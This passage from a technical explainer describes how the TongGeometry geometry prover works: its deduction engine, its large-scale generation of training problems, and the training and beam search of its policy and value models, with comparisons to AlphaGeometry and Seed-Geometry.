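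Removing reorderings does not stop the number of paths from multiplying with every new action, though press reports suggest otherwise. According to China Daily, the representation shrinks the search space by several orders of magnitude and effectively solves the "path explosion problem". Yang (2026) makes the same claim in *我国在通用人工智能逻辑推理领域实现重大跨越*, a report for the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*. A reduction of that size is plausible, since ten independent actions alone can be ordered in more than three million ways.

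### Starting from a given problem

An ordering like the three-rule scheme suits a search for new problems better than a search for a proof. The program starts with an empty diagram when it looks for new problems, so it can draw everything in canonical order. To solve a given problem, it has to add the missing points at the end of an existing diagram.

In the 2024 olympiad problem, the point Z depends only on A and the incentre I, so it belongs to stage 2. The point X belongs to a later stage because the program must first construct the incentre, the point where the incircle touches AC, and the opposite point of the incircle, where the tangent parallel to AC touches it. X is the point where that tangent meets BC. A rule that forbids returning to an earlier stage would reject Z once X was in the diagram, even though the proof needs Z.

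A solver that drops the ordering can reach the same enlarged diagram in more than one way. Four independent auxiliary constructions can be added in 24 orders, and a search could hold several of these at once. This duplication matters much less than it does in the search for new problems, which has to draw the whole diagram, because a proof usually needs only a few constructions beyond the given diagram.

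According to *Seed-Prover*, Seed-Geometry converts a new problem's representation into a canonical form before running its engine and starting to search. Two descriptions of the same problem can therefore start from the same form, even if they list the points in different orders.

TongGeometry's solver uses the same kinds of states and actions as the problem search, and the engine updates the facts in the same way after each construction. The solver starts from the diagram of the given problem, and each auxiliary construction produces a new state. The solver can therefore save a partial solution and return to it, as the problem search can.

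The two language models guide the solver's search through this tree. The policy model proposes an action, and the value model estimates how many more actions the proof needs from a given state. Both models learn from diagrams that the problem search generated, and the solver then uses them on problems that people enter.

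## The rule engine that works out each diagram's consequences

After each drawing action, TongGeometry's rule engine derives the new facts that follow from adding the object to the current state. It stops when no more facts can be derived or when it reaches a fixed limit. The next action then starts from the enlarged set of facts.

### Ten kinds of fact

The journal version of the TongGeometry paper lists ten kinds of fact. The two full proofs of the 2024 olympiad problem in Zhang and colleagues' preprint contain all of them except parallel lines. In the examples below, E and F are the points where the incircle touches AC and AB, and e and f are the points opposite them on the incircle.

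| Kind of fact | Example as printed | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Collinear points | eqline (Yf, Zf) | Y, Z and f lie on one line |
| Concyclic points | eqcircle (None, CPY, None, PYZ) | C, P, Y and Z lie on one circle |
| Congruent segments | cong (AI, IZ) | AI and IZ are equally long |
| Midpoint | midp (I, AZ) | I is the midpoint of AZ |
| Parallel lines | not in these proofs | for example, KL is parallel to BC |
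| Perpendicular lines | perp (AEI) | AE is perpendicular to EI |
| Equal angles | eqangle (KIL, XPY) | ∠KIL = ∠XPY |
| Equal ratios | eqratio (AB, AL, AZ, AI) | AB/AL = AZ/AI |
| Similar triangles | simtri (ABZ, ALI) | ABZ and ALI have the same shape |
| Congruent triangles | contri (AFI, ZfI) | AFI and ZfI have the same shape and size |

The list contains no inequalities, and the only angle of fixed size is the right angle. None of these kinds of fact can directly express the answer to Langley's puzzle, that a certain angle is 30°. AlphaGeometry's language, however, can express that an angle or a ratio has a given value, as Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) show in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, their paper on the second version of Google DeepMind's prover.

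### Equivalence classes

Most of these facts relate two things that are the same in some respect, such as length, direction or shape. Such relations are transitive, so if triangle ABC is congruent to DEF, and DEF is congruent to GHI, then ABC is congruent to GHI. A program can therefore sort triangles into equivalence classes of congruent triangles. TongGeometry's handlers, the pieces of code that manage the stored facts, use such classes.

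Suppose the engine has recorded that triangle ABC is congruent to DEF and that GHI is congruent to JKL. It then has two classes of two triangles each. To find every triangle congruent to ABC, the engine looks up ABC's class and then reads off its other member, DEF. To test whether ABC is congruent to JKL, it looks up both triangles' classes and finds that they differ.

Now a rule shows that DEF is congruent to GHI. The engine merges the class containing ABC and DEF with the class containing GHI and JKL. ABC is then also congruent to GHI and JKL, and DEF to JKL, without the engine having to derive these three pairs separately. This shortens the record more as the class grows, since 20 congruent triangles form 190 pairs but need only 20 entries.

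The order of the letters matters, because "ABC is congruent to DEF" also means that A corresponds to D, B to E and C to F. Pairing BCA with EFD gives the same correspondence, but pairing BAC with DEF gives a different one. A store that treated these two correspondences as the same would equate the wrong sides.

The engine handles collinearity the same way. The printed fact eqline (Yf, Zf) means that two names refer to the same line. All the names of one line belong to one class, so a rule about that line needs to run only once.

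Perpendicularity can link classes of parallel lines. If line p is perpendicular to line r, then every line parallel to p is perpendicular to every line parallel to r, so one link between the two classes covers all these pairs. Perpendicularity does not form classes of its own, because two lines perpendicular to the same line are parallel to each other.

Grouping objects also avoids a lot of searching. According to Chervonyi and colleagues, the time AlphaGeometry's original engine took to look for similar triangles grew, in the worst case, with the eighth power of the number of points, so doubling the points could make the search 256 times as long. Their new engine goes through the triangles once, computes a label for each triangle's shape from the known equations, and reports a similar pair whenever a label repeats. Doubling the points makes that pass only about eight times as long.

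### From a circumcircle to its consequences

A small example shows how the engine gets from an action to new facts. A diagram contains triangle ABC, with M the midpoint of AB and N the midpoint of AC. The engine has already recorded that MA = MB, NA = NC and MN is parallel to BC. The program then draws the circumcircle of ABC with centre O. This action supplies the seed facts that A, B and C lie on a circle around O and that OA = OB = OC.

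Forward chaining with ordinary school rules then runs as follows:

1. O and M are each equally far from A and B, so OM is perpendicular to AB. For the same reason, ON is perpendicular to AC.
2. The angles at M and N are both right angles, so A, M, O and N lie on one circle.
3. Angles on the same chord of that circle are equal, so ∠AMN = ∠AON.

MN is parallel to BC, so ∠AMN and ∠ABC were already in the same class. The third round adds ∠AON to that class, which gives ∠AON = ∠ABC without another rule.

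TongGeometry works breadth-first, processing all the facts from one round before the facts they produce. It therefore reaches each fact in as few rounds as its rules allow. The resulting proof is not always the shortest, because a fact reached in few rounds may still depend on many others.

The engine also records each new fact's parents, which are the facts a rule used to derive it. In the example, the parents of the circle through A, M, O and N are the two perpendiculars. Their parents are the equal lengths from the circumcircle and the midpoints. Following the parents back from a claim gives its proof, as in AlphaGeometry's traceback.

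The printed proofs show these records. Each line names a fact and its parents, and a number after each parent gives the step that proved it. Some parents are numbered 0 and have no step of their own. Many of these are immediate, such as AI = IZ after the program has extended AI by its own length. Others take some work to check. For example, step 15 of the first proof uses ∠FEe = ∠YCP. Both angles equal ∠BAP, the first by the circle through A, E, I and F and the second by the circumcircle of ABC. The proof's 33 numbered steps therefore omit part of the derivation from the problem statement.

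The process always ends eventually, because a fixed set of points allows only finitely many facts of these ten kinds. It can take a long time in a large diagram, so TongGeometry limits the number of iterations. If the engine reaches the limit before the closure, a missing claim may not need an auxiliary construction, since a few more iterations might have produced it.

Speed matters because the search runs the engine repeatedly. According to *Seed-Prover*, ByteDance's engineers rewrote TongGeometry's Python engine in C++ for Seed-Geometry and made it roughly 100 times faster. They considered this crucial because forward chaining slows down considerably when a search gets deep and wide.

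### Angle chasing without equations

TongGeometry uses only a deductive database and chases angles with rules that combine known equalities. AlphaGeometry's DD+AR instead passes sums of angles to an algebra component.

Suppose the engine knows that ∠ABC = ∠CDE and ∠CBD = ∠EDF. At B, turning from AB to BC and then from BC to BD has the same effect as turning from AB straight to BD, so ∠ABC + ∠CBD = ∠ABD. At D, the same reasoning gives ∠CDE + ∠EDF = ∠CDF. The parts are equal in pairs, so the totals are too:

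∠ABD = ∠CDF

If the first two angles are each 40° and the other two are each 25°, both totals are 65°. Because these are full angles, the rule holds however the lines are arranged around B and D.

The rule also works by subtraction. Step 13 of the first printed proof starts from ∠AFI = ∠ZfI and ∠AFf = ∠YfI. Subtracting the first equality from the second gives ∠IFf = ∠YfZ. Since I lies on the line Ff, ∠IFf is 0°. So ∠YfZ is also 0°, and Y, f and Z lie on one line. The proof uses this collinearity to show that C, Y, Z and P lie on a circle.

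An algebraic engine reaches the same conclusion in the first example. With s(AB) again standing for the direction of line AB, the two known equalities become:

- s(AB) − s(BC) = s(CD) − s(DE)
- s(BC) − s(BD) = s(DE) − s(DF)

Adding them cancels s(BC) and s(DE) and leaves s(AB) − s(BD) = s(CD) − s(DF), which is again ∠ABD = ∠CDF.

The rule works here because the two equalities share two lines, BC and DE. Algebra can also combine equalities that share fewer. Let the letters below stand for the directions of ten lines:

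- a − d = p − g
- b − a = q − h
- c − b = g − r
- d − c = h − t

Adding all four equations cancels a, b, c, d, g and h and leaves p − r = t − q, an equality between two angles. But any two of the equations share only one line, so adding two of them leaves six directions, too many for an equality between two angles. Gaussian elimination finds p − r = t − q immediately, but an engine that combines only two equalities at a time, and keeps a result only if it is also an equality between two angles, would discard every sum of two equations and never reach it.

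Chervonyi and colleagues removed the explicit rules about perpendicular and parallel lines from their engine because the algebra makes those deductions automatically. Duan and colleagues use elimination to write every direction in terms of a few independent ones, then search for equal differences between pairs of directions. Fourteen points can determine up to 91 lines, which form 4,095 pairs. Yuclid, the geometry engine of a larger theorem prover, saves some of this work by keeping the equations in solved form and updating them as new facts arrive (*Aristotle*, 2025).

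Rules have the advantage that each step is a short deduction from named facts. An equation produced by elimination may combine dozens of others, and the program then has to work out which of them the proof needs.

Elimination also needs care when it divides by two. Suppose it gives 2m = 2n, where m and n are the directions of two lines. The lines may be parallel, but they may also be perpendicular, because twice 90° is 180°, which counts as 0° for full angles. For example, the two bisectors of a pair of crossing lines are perpendicular, but twice the direction of either one equals the sum of the directions of the crossing lines.

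A TongGeometry-style engine may fail on some problems because it lacks algebra. Seed-Geometry, which follows the same forward-chaining design, failed on a few olympiad problems that AlphaGeometry2 solved. *Seed-Prover* describes these as computation problems rather than proof problems, and suggests that AlphaGeometry2 may have solved them because it has an algebraic engine. In one of them, Problem 4 of 2009, the task is to find all possible sizes of an angle.

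### What the engine reads from the figure

With full angles, the engine doesn't need to check which side of a line a point lies on, but some rules still depend on the order of points. TongGeometry determines this order from the points' numerical coordinates.

A well-known false proof that all triangles are isosceles shows what can go wrong without one. In a triangle ABC, let P be the point where the bisector of angle A meets the perpendicular bisector of BC. Let Q and R be the feet of the perpendiculars from P to the lines AB and AC.

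1. Triangles AQP and ARP are congruent, so AQ = AR and PQ = PR.
2. P is equally far from B and C, so PB = PC.
3. The right-angled triangles PQB and PRC are therefore congruent, so QB = RC.
4. Adding the pieces gives AB = AQ + QB = AR + RC = AC.

The first three steps are correct. The fourth is wrong unless AB and AC are equal, because otherwise one foot lies on its side of the triangle and the other lies beyond the end of its side. For example, if AB = 6 and AC = 10, then AQ = AR = 8 and QB = RC = 2. R lies between A and C, so AC = 8 + 2 = 10, but Q lies beyond B, so AB = 8 − 2 = 6. The mistake is hard to see because both feet can easily end up between the corners in a rough sketch.

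An engine with coordinates doesn't make this mistake. Its rule for adding segments applies only if Q lies between A and B and R lies between A and C, and the coordinates show that Q is not between A and B. The comparable engine in *GenesisGeo* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) likewise adds the equation AB + BC = AC only if B lies on the segment AC.

The figure also provides information that full angles leave out. For example, two triangles can each have two sides of length 1, with a turn between those sides of 50° anticlockwise in one triangle and 130° clockwise in the other. The two full angles are equal, but the triangles have different shapes. Zhu and colleagues' engine therefore checks whether the corners of both triangles run in the same direction, clockwise or anticlockwise, before it applies a rule about similar triangles.

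Other engines use the figure in similar ways. Duan and colleagues note that their deduction rules already need numerical checks, such as checking that three points do not lie on one line. Yuclid uses the figure even earlier. It lists every rule application whose conditions and conclusion are numerically true in the figure before it tries to prove any of them.

The engine may read from the figure that Q lies beyond B, but it must derive an equality such as AQ = AR from the rules. The numerical check stops a rule from applying where its conditions fail, but it cannot prove that something true in this figure is true in every figure.

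A proof that depends on the order of the points in one figure covers only the cases with that order. Another triangle that satisfies the same hypotheses may have its points in a different order, and may need a separate argument. In the false proof, for instance, Q lies beyond B when AB is the shorter side, but R lies beyond C when AC is shorter.

The 2024 olympiad problem states that AB < AC < BC. None of TongGeometry's ten kinds of fact can express this condition, so it can affect the proof only through the figure. The printed proofs also don't mention the order or orientation of points, so a reader who wants a complete argument has to find where the proof depends on them. AlphaGeometry2 includes such checks as proof steps, for example that two points are distinct, that one segment is shorter than another, or that two triangles have the same orientation. These checks still come from the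 figure, but a reader can see which ones the proof needs.

In the journal version, Zhang and colleagues defend their use of the figure on the grounds that competition marking normally allows contestants to take such relations from an accurate drawing. In line with this, a 2024 gold medallist examined both of TongGeometry's solutions to that year's problem and judged them correct. The proofs are therefore good enough for an olympiad, but they would not pass a proof checker such as Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results, so the order of the points would need a proof too.

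### The engines without their language models

Zhang and colleagues also compared the two rule engines without a language model to suggest auxiliary constructions. They used IMO-AG-30 and MO-TG-225, their own set of 225 problems from various mathematical olympiads.

| Engine | IMO-AG-30 | MO-TG-225 |
|---|---:|---:|
| AlphaGeometry's DD+AR | 14 | 74 |
| TongGeometry's deductive database | 18 | 101 |

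TongGeometry's engine solved about 29% more problems on the first set and 36% more on the second. It solved 18 problems on IMO-AG-30, more than the average contestant and as many as Trinh and colleagues solved by adding hand-written construction templates to DD+AR. Duan and colleagues wrote their own, much faster version of DD+AR, which solved 15 of the 30 problems without auxiliary constructions. This suggests that AlphaGeometry's score was not unusually low for an engine of its type.

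The engine without algebra did better, which is surprising because adding algebra had doubled the score of an older deductive database. Zhang and colleagues attribute their result to a redesigned and optimised deductive database, and call AlphaGeometry's engine "redundant and suboptimal". But the comparison changes the whole engine, and the preprint has no test of TongGeometry's engine with algebra added, so the result doesn't show that angle rules are better than equations. A wider choice of rules could have outweighed the deductions lost by leaving out algebra.

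How a problem is drawn can also affect the score. The points E, F, e and f are not in the statement of the 2024 problem, but TongGeometry's diagram includes them and its proofs use them. If a drawing language needs such points to construct the figure, the engine has them before any search for auxiliary constructions begins. Another language might draw the same figure without them.

TongGeometry and AlphaGeometry use different languages, so Zhang and colleagues had to translate the problems in both sets from one to the other. When Duan and colleagues ran their own comparison with AlphaGeometry, they tried to match the starting diagrams. For example, if AlphaGeometry's language introduced the centre of a circle to draw it, they added the centre to their own version.

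## The thirty-day search for training problems

TongGeometry generates the examples from which its language models learn to choose auxiliary constructions. Zhang and colleagues ran the program for 30 days on 10,368 processor cores. It drew diagrams, derived their consequences and looked for theorems whose proofs need points that are not in their statements.

### What a solver must invent

Each fact the engine derives has a construction sequence and a proof sequence. The construction sequence contains the fewest actions needed to draw all the points in the fact. The proof sequence contains the actions that draw every point in the fact's proof.

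The proof sequence always includes the construction sequence. If it contains nothing else, the engine can prove the fact from the problem's own figure. If it contains more, a solver must invent the extra steps. These steps are the dependency difference of Trinh and colleagues, expressed as drawing actions.

The journal version, in which Zhang and colleagues set out the method, illustrates it with a diagram of nine actions. (The incentre is E here, and I is a different point.)

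1. Draw a triangle ABC.
2. Mark the midpoint D of BC.
3. Mark the incentre E.
4. Drop a perpendicular from E to BC, with foot F.
5. Drop a perpendicular from E to AC, with foot G.
6. Drop a perpendicular from E to AB, with foot H.
7. Mark the point I where the lines EF and GH cross.
8. Draw the parallel to BC through I, and mark the point J where it meets AB.
9. Mark the point K where the same parallel meets AC.

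A classical theorem about this figure is that A, I and D lie on one line. The theorem's construction sequence is the first seven actions. D can be constructed from the triangle alone, but constructing I requires the lines EF and GH, which require the three feet, which require the incentre. The theorem does not depend on J or K.

The proof does need them:

1. EI is perpendicular to BC, and therefore to JK. EH is perpendicular to AB, which passes through J. The right angles at I and H put E, I, H and J on one circle. In the same way, E, I, G and K lie on another.
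2. Angles on the chord EI are equal in each circle, so ∠EJI = ∠EHI and ∠EKI = ∠EGI.
3. EG and EH are both radii of the incircle, so triangle EGH has equal angles at G and H. Triangle EJK then has equal angles at J and K, which gives EJ = EK.
4. EI is perpendicular to JK, so I is the midpoint of JK.
5. JK is parallel to BC, so triangle AJK is a scaled copy of triangle ABC. The scaling takes the midpoint of JK to the midpoint of BC, so the line AI passes through D.

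The proof sequence contains all nine actions, including the two for J and K that are not in the problem. In the resulting training example, the first seven actions and the goal form the problem, and the last two actions form the answer.

Some facts in the same diagram are no use for this purpose, such as the fact that I is the midpoint of JK. J and K now appear in the statement, so they belong to the construction sequence, and neither the statement nor the proof involves D. Both sequences therefore contain the same eight actions, and their difference is empty.

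### An error in the printed goal

The journal version prints the goal of this example as AI = DI. As a statement about lengths, that is false in general.

A triangle with AB = 13, AC = 14 and BC = 15 is enough to check it. Put B at (0, 0) and C at (15, 0), which places A at (6.6, 11.2). The midpoint D is at (7.5, 0) and the incentre E at (7, 4), so the line EF is the vertical line x = 7. The other feet are G at (10.2, 6.4) and H at about (3.55, 6.03), and the line through them crosses x = 7 at a height of about 6.22. I is therefore at about (7, 6.22), and the two lengths are:

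- AI = √(0.4² + 4.98²) ≈ 4.99
- DI = √(0.5² + 6.22²) ≈ 6.24

The three points lie on one line, because the slopes from A to I and from I to D are both about −12.44.

In general, AI/AD = 1 − BC/(AB + AC). AI and DI are equal only if this ratio is one half, which happens when AB + AC is twice BC. A triangle with AB = 13, AC = 15 and BC = 14 has the same three side lengths and satisfies the false equation AI = DI, so measuring a single figure could mislead a reader.

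The equals sign may stand for an equality of lines, as in the engine's "eqline" facts. If so, the printed goal is the correct theorem.

### Tracing a proof backwards

Backward tracing finds both sequences from records the program already has. To get the proof sequence, the program starts at a fact and follows the parents of each step until it reaches facts that come directly from drawing actions. It collects every point along the way and the actions that draw them. To get the construction sequence, it starts from the points in the fact and follows only the inputs of the drawing actions. The program can do this for every fact in a closure, so one diagram can supply many problems.

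This procedure's weakness is that the engine keeps only the first proof it finds. Suppose B, C and X lie on a circle centred at A. The engine puts the lengths AB, AX and AC in one class, and may do so by recording AB = AX and then AX = AC. Tracing AB = AC backwards then leads through X, so X looks like an auxiliary construction. The proof doesn't need X, though, because AB = AC follows directly from B and C lying on the circle.

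The breadth-first order causes similar trouble. If a proof that uses point X takes two rounds and a proof without X takes five, the engine records the one with X. A model trained on such examples would learn to add unnecessary points.

TongGeometry therefore makes an extra check on the points that tracing suggests. Such checks usually delete points and rerun the engine, as AlphaGeometry's does.

The time needed for checking depends on how many combinations the program tries. For ten suspected points, AlphaGeometry's exhaustive method could need up to 1,023 runs of the engine, one for each non-empty subset. Chervonyi and colleagues instead try to remove the points one at a time, starting with those that no other point depends on, which takes only ten runs. The program can't delete any of the points that remain, although a different, smaller set might also have worked. Zhu and colleagues save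 more time by checking problems together when they share premises and suspected points, which makes this stage about five times faster.

### Symmetric problems

The nine-action diagram has a mirror symmetry, which a map on its points describes:

| Point | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to | A | C | B | D | E | F | H | G | I | K | J |

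The map turns every action into an action in the list. "The midpoint of BC" becomes "the midpoint of CB", which is still D, and "the foot on AC" becomes "the foot on AB". The goal stays the same because the map does not change A, I or D. The triangle can have three different sides, since the symmetry is in the instructions for drawing the figure. If the program had drawn J but not K, the map would fail for the full diagram, though the problem without auxiliary points would still be symmetric.

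Some problems also have a rotational symmetry, in which A takes the place of B, B of C, and C of A. In their preprint, Zhang and colleagues give an example that the search found. Let H be the point where the altitudes of triangle ABC meet, N the centre of the circle through the feet of the altitudes, and P the centre of the circle through B, C and H. Then N is the midpoint of AP.

A quick proof uses vectors with the triangle's circumcentre as the origin. Then H = A + B + C and P = B + C. N is halfway from the origin to H, so N = (A + B + C)/2 = (A + P)/2, which is the midpoint of AP. This version's only symmetry is swapping B and C. Adding the centres of the circles through A, C and H and through A, B and H gives three segments, each joining a vertex to the centre of the circle through H and the other two vertices. All three segments have midpoint N, and replacing A with B, B with C and C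 with A takes each segment to the next.

Geometers already knew this lemma and many of the others the search found. Rediscovering them adds nothing to mathematics, but they are useful in a training set because olympiad proofs often rely on such lemmas.

Zhang and colleagues look for symmetry because it usually helps make an olympiad problem elegant. Most of the theorems AlphaGeometry generated lacked this symmetry, which Trinh and colleagues considered an advantage because it meant human taste had not restricted the theorems.

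### How the search chooses where to go

In December 2025, Duan and colleagues likened TongGeometry's problem generation to that of GeoGen, which adds a few objects to a triangle or quadrilateral and had produced more than 100 problems. They also complained that further technical details were missing. The journal version of the TongGeometry paper, published in January 2026, describes several kinds of guidance.

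For basic guidance, Zhang and colleagues used statistics on the drawing actions in 196 existing olympiad problems to steer the search towards actions that people use. AlphaGeometry instead chose uniformly among the eligible actions.

Even mild preferences have a large effect over several steps. Suppose midpoints made up 10% of the actions in the 196 problems and excentres 1%. A search that chose each step independently at these frequencies would draw three midpoints in a row once in 1,000 attempts, and three excentres in a row once in a million.

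The search also returns to stored states that look promising, and scores each 8, 4, 2 or 1 according to the type of fact. If the program chose these states in proportion to their scores, it would return eight times as often to a state scoring 8 as to one scoring 1. It would then spend more of its time building on diagrams that already have interesting properties.

One of the stored diagrams includes the mixtilinear incircle, a circle that touches two sides of a triangle and the inside of its circumcircle. A coach of the US olympiad team has called this the "richest configuration" in olympiad geometry. TongGeometry reached it by drawing, and the search could then build harder problems from it.

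The search is likely to find overlapping theorems when it returns to a stored state. Everything true of a diagram stays true after the program adds another point, so two continuations of the same state share all of that state's theorems. The search therefore includes a filter to reduce this overlap.

The search also stops early when a diagram becomes too symmetric. A useful diagram has enough symmetry to be elegant, but not so much that its theorems are obvious. In a regular hexagon with its centre marked, for example, the six sides and the six segments from the centre to the corners are all equally long. This gives 66 equalities between pairs of segments, none of which would make a good problem.

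### What the run produced

A configuration is a figure together with its auxiliary constructions, and a problem is a configuration with a goal. Zhang and colleagues report the following totals.

| What the search counted | Number |
|---|---:|
| Paths followed | 170,883,417 |
| Unique paths | 143,379,886 |
| Unique states | about 1.85 billion |
| Configurations that need auxiliary constructions | 109,157,477 |
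| Unique configurations | 70,703,508 |
| Problems after filtering | 6,688,310,403 |
| Symmetric problems | 4,096,680,574 |

All 6.7 billion problems need at least one auxiliary construction, and about 61% are symmetric. AlphaGeometry's data took a similar amount of processor time and included about 9 million examples that need an auxiliary construction, so TongGeometry's total is more than 700 times larger.

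The difference in variety is probably much smaller than that, because each unique configuration has an average of about 95 goals. In the nine-action example, one goal could be that A, I and D are collinear and another that ∠BAI = ∠BAD. A solver would draw J and K for either, so a model could learn little more about choosing points from the second problem.

The number of such goals that count as different problems depends on the filter, and a looser filter would yield more problems from the same diagrams. Zhu and colleagues discard a goal such as "AB is parallel to AC", because it only means that A, B and C lie on one line. They also treat two angle equalities as the same if the corresponding lines are parallel.

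Comparisons with later systems run into the same difficulty. *Seed-Prover* reports that a similar search by ByteDance's Seed-Geometry found over 230 million unique problems in a little more than seven days. That is far fewer per day than TongGeometry's 6.7 billion in 30 days, yet ByteDance's team says its search was eight times as efficient. The two claims are consistent if "problem" here means a configuration, which would fit the team's training data of figures paired with auxiliary constructions, without goals. On that reading, TongGeometry found about 3.6 million configurations a day, counting repeats, and Seed-Geometry found about 30 million.

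Problems that need many auxiliary constructions are probably scarce in all of these collections. Zhu and colleagues report that about 90% of the problems in their data need only one auxiliary point. If the same share held for TongGeometry's 70.7 million unique configurations, and problems became ten times rarer with each additional point, about 7 million would need at least two points, 700,000 at least three and 70,000 at least four.

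Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint that their models fail on problems that require several interrelated new points. They suggest the data may be responsible, because the number of examples falls exponentially as sequences get longer. A longer run of the same search would add examples of every length, but most of them would still be short.

### How systematic the search is

The team calls its method "principled tree search" in a passage that Peking University (2026) quotes. The canonical representation keeps the tree orderly by removing reorderings of the same actions. The search samples paths through the tree at random, with the guidance making some much more likely than others, rather than working through it branch by branch. It is therefore not guaranteed to find every theorem, even among fairly small diagrams.

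About 27.5 million of the 170.9 million paths the search followed, or 16%, were repeats. There would have been none if it had worked through the branches in order.

Random sampling that spread its paths evenly would hardly ever repeat a path either, because the tree is so large. The journal version estimates its size at about 10⁵⁶, so the run's 143 million unique paths cover less than one part in 10⁴⁷. A 16% repetition rate is therefore high. Some of the repeats may be short paths that ended early, but the rate suggests that the guidance kept bringing the search back to a small part of the tree.

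"Guided sampling" therefore describes the run more accurately than "systematic search". The guidance also makes the run productive, since paths chosen uniformly from such a tree would mostly lead to diagrams unsuitable for a contest.

Relying on human problems biases the search towards geometry that people already like. Zhang and colleagues concede the bias in the journal version. Chervonyi and colleagues deliberately avoided it in AlphaGeometry2 by generating data from random diagrams. They argue that random diagrams rule out contamination from existing problems and can lead to theorems beyond established human knowledge.

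The bias helps a program solve olympiad problems, because it trains on the kinds of figure that olympiad authors draw, but it would hinder a program meant to discover unfamiliar geometry, which would rarely try combinations of actions that the 196 problems lack. Random sampling also retains some human influence. Trinh and colleagues attribute AlphaGeometry's rediscovery of known theorems partly to actions such as "take the excentre", which people included in its drawing language because they already knew those points were important.

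Zhang and colleagues say that they selected the 225 problems in the MO-TG-225 test from this pool of 196, but they do not explain how the test came to have more problems than the pool. None of the test problems appears in the training data, so the models could not have memorised their solutions. But the search's preferences came from the same pool, which could make MO-TG-225 somewhat easier for TongGeometry than an unrelated set of olympiad problems.

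### Problems selected for contests

In 2024, while the search was still in its initial phase, Zhang and colleagues submitted ten of its problems to two contests. Two strong olympiad students had first examined a batch by hand. The Beijing round of China's National High School Mathematics League received four and used one as its only geometry problem. The US Ersatz Math Olympiad (USEMO) received the other six and shortlisted two, after its organiser had heavily edited their wording. Shortlisted problems are not necessarily used in the contest, although Peking University's report says that all three problems "appeared" in the contests. Volunteers run the American contest, which is not part of the selection for the US team, according to USEMO (2023). The contest's 2024 page names a laboratory in Peking University's AI institute, where several of TongGeometry's authors work, as that year's sponsor.

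## How the trained models search for a proof

The thirty-day search produced more than 70 million figures with theorems that need extra points. TongGeometry's team used them to train the policy model, which proposes the next construction, and the value model, which estimates how many more constructions the proof needs.

### What the models learn from

Both models started from the 1.3-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on program code. That is about nine times as many parameters as AlphaGeometry's model has. A code model suits the job because TongGeometry writes each construction as a line of code, such as Z = ExtendEqual(A, I).

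The training data contains about 10 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads, according to the journal version. Each example consists of a context, a goal and the auxiliary constructions. In the nine-action diagram described earlier, the auxiliary constructions are the actions that draw J and K. The policy model learns to write the auxiliary constructions from the context and the goal.

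The value model learns from the same example how many constructions remain, which is two before the program draws J and one afterward. Zhang and colleagues call this process-based reward learning because the training signal covers each step instead of only the final success or failure.

These numbers come from the proof the engine recorded, so they are too high if a shorter one exists. Training may also differ from use, because a finished proof contains only useful points, while a search produces many diagrams with useless ones. A value model trained only on finished proofs would have little basis for judging those diagrams.

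### Training without the goal, then with it

Training had two stages. In each training step, the program reads a batch of examples and adjusts the model's parameters. The first stage ran for 45,000 steps with a placeholder in place of the goal, so the model was given only the figure and learned which constructions tend to go with it. The second stage ran for another 200 steps with the real goals.

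The amount of data fits this order. Ten billion tokens spread over the 6.7 billion problems would be about one and a half tokens each, too few to write out any problem. Spread over the 70.7 million unique configurations, they come to about 140 tokens each, enough for a dozen or so drawing actions. Each configuration has about 95 goals on average, so using the goals from the start would often have shown the model the same figure again with much the same answer.

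ByteDance's numbers for Seed-Geometry are similar. *Seed-Prover* gives 38 billion tokens for 230 million problems, or about 165 per problem, which supports the earlier reading that these "problems" are configurations without goals. ByteDance's team never showed its model the goal, and found that this made training and solving more manageable. But a model that can't see the goal makes the same suggestions for every question about a figure, even when two questions need different points.

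### Too many one-point problems

Most of the generated problems probably need only one extra point. If each additional point makes a problem ten times rarer, as assumed before, then out of 1,000 problems, about 900 need one point, 90 need two, 9 need three and 1 needs four.

Splitting the longer answers into single steps doesn't help. All 1,000 problems pass through a state with one point to go, but only 100 have a state with two to go, 10 with three and 1 with four. A value model that had learned no geometry could be right for 90% of these 1,111 states by always predicting "one".

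The team therefore used balanced sampling, which shows the models long constructions more often than they occur in the data. For example, a program can first pick a number from one to four with equal probability, then pick a problem that needs that many points. Four problems, one of each kind, pass through 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 states, and four of these are one point from the end. A model that always answered "one" would then be right only 40% of the time.

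Balancing only repeats the rare examples. At the tenfold rate, about 70,000 of the 70.7 million configurations need four or more points. If they made up a quarter of 70 million training examples, each would appear about 250 times, and the models might memorise them instead of learning anything general.

The team also trained a separate policy model for problems that the search does not solve within five steps. A partial solution contains five constructions by then, and at the same tenfold rate, only about 700 configurations in the whole collection would need six or more.

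### The search, step by step

To solve a problem, TongGeometry runs the following loop:

1. The engine computes the closure of the given diagram.
2. If the closure contains the goal, the search stops and the program traces the proof.
3. Otherwise, the policy model writes 256 candidate actions.
4. The program scores each candidate, using the value model's estimate and the average log probability that the policy model gave it.
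5. The program sends the 64 candidates with the best scores to the processor cores.
6. Each core adds its candidate to the diagram and runs the engine to closure. If the goal appears, the problem is solved.
7. If not, the enlarged diagrams go back to step 3, until the search reaches its depth limit.

TongGeometry and AlphaGeometry both use beam search, but AlphaGeometry ranks partial solutions only by the language model's probability. TongGeometry also uses a value model, an idea that Zhang and colleagues trace to Go programs, which combine a policy for choosing moves with an estimate of how good a position is.

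The score in step 4 has the following general form:

score = a × (average log probability) − b × (estimated steps remaining)

The weights a and b are positive, so the score favours actions to which the policy model assigns a high probability and that seem to bring the proof close to its end. The preprint does not give the weights' values. InfoQ (2025) quotes Simon Frieder, an Oxford researcher who worked on the rival prover Newclid, calling TongGeometry a closed system, so outsiders could not look the values up in its code at that time either.

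Changing the weights can change which candidate the program tries. Suppose one candidate has an average log probability of −0.2 and an estimated three steps to go, while another has −0.9 and one step to go. If both weights are 1, the scores are −3.2 and −1.9, so the program tries the second candidate. If b is 0.1 and the other weight is still 1, the scores are −0.5 and −1.0, so it tries the first.

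Averaging the log probability matters because some actions take more text to write than others. ExtendEqual(A, I) has a name and two inputs, while IntersectLineLine(X, e, Y, f) has a name and four. If the model gives each part a probability of 0.8, the shorter action has a total probability of 0.8³ ≈ 0.51 and the longer one 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. Averaged over the parts, the log probability is about −0.22 for both. *Seed-Prover* instead describes a ranking by cumulative log probability, which penalises longer text.

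### Why the program ranks before it reasons

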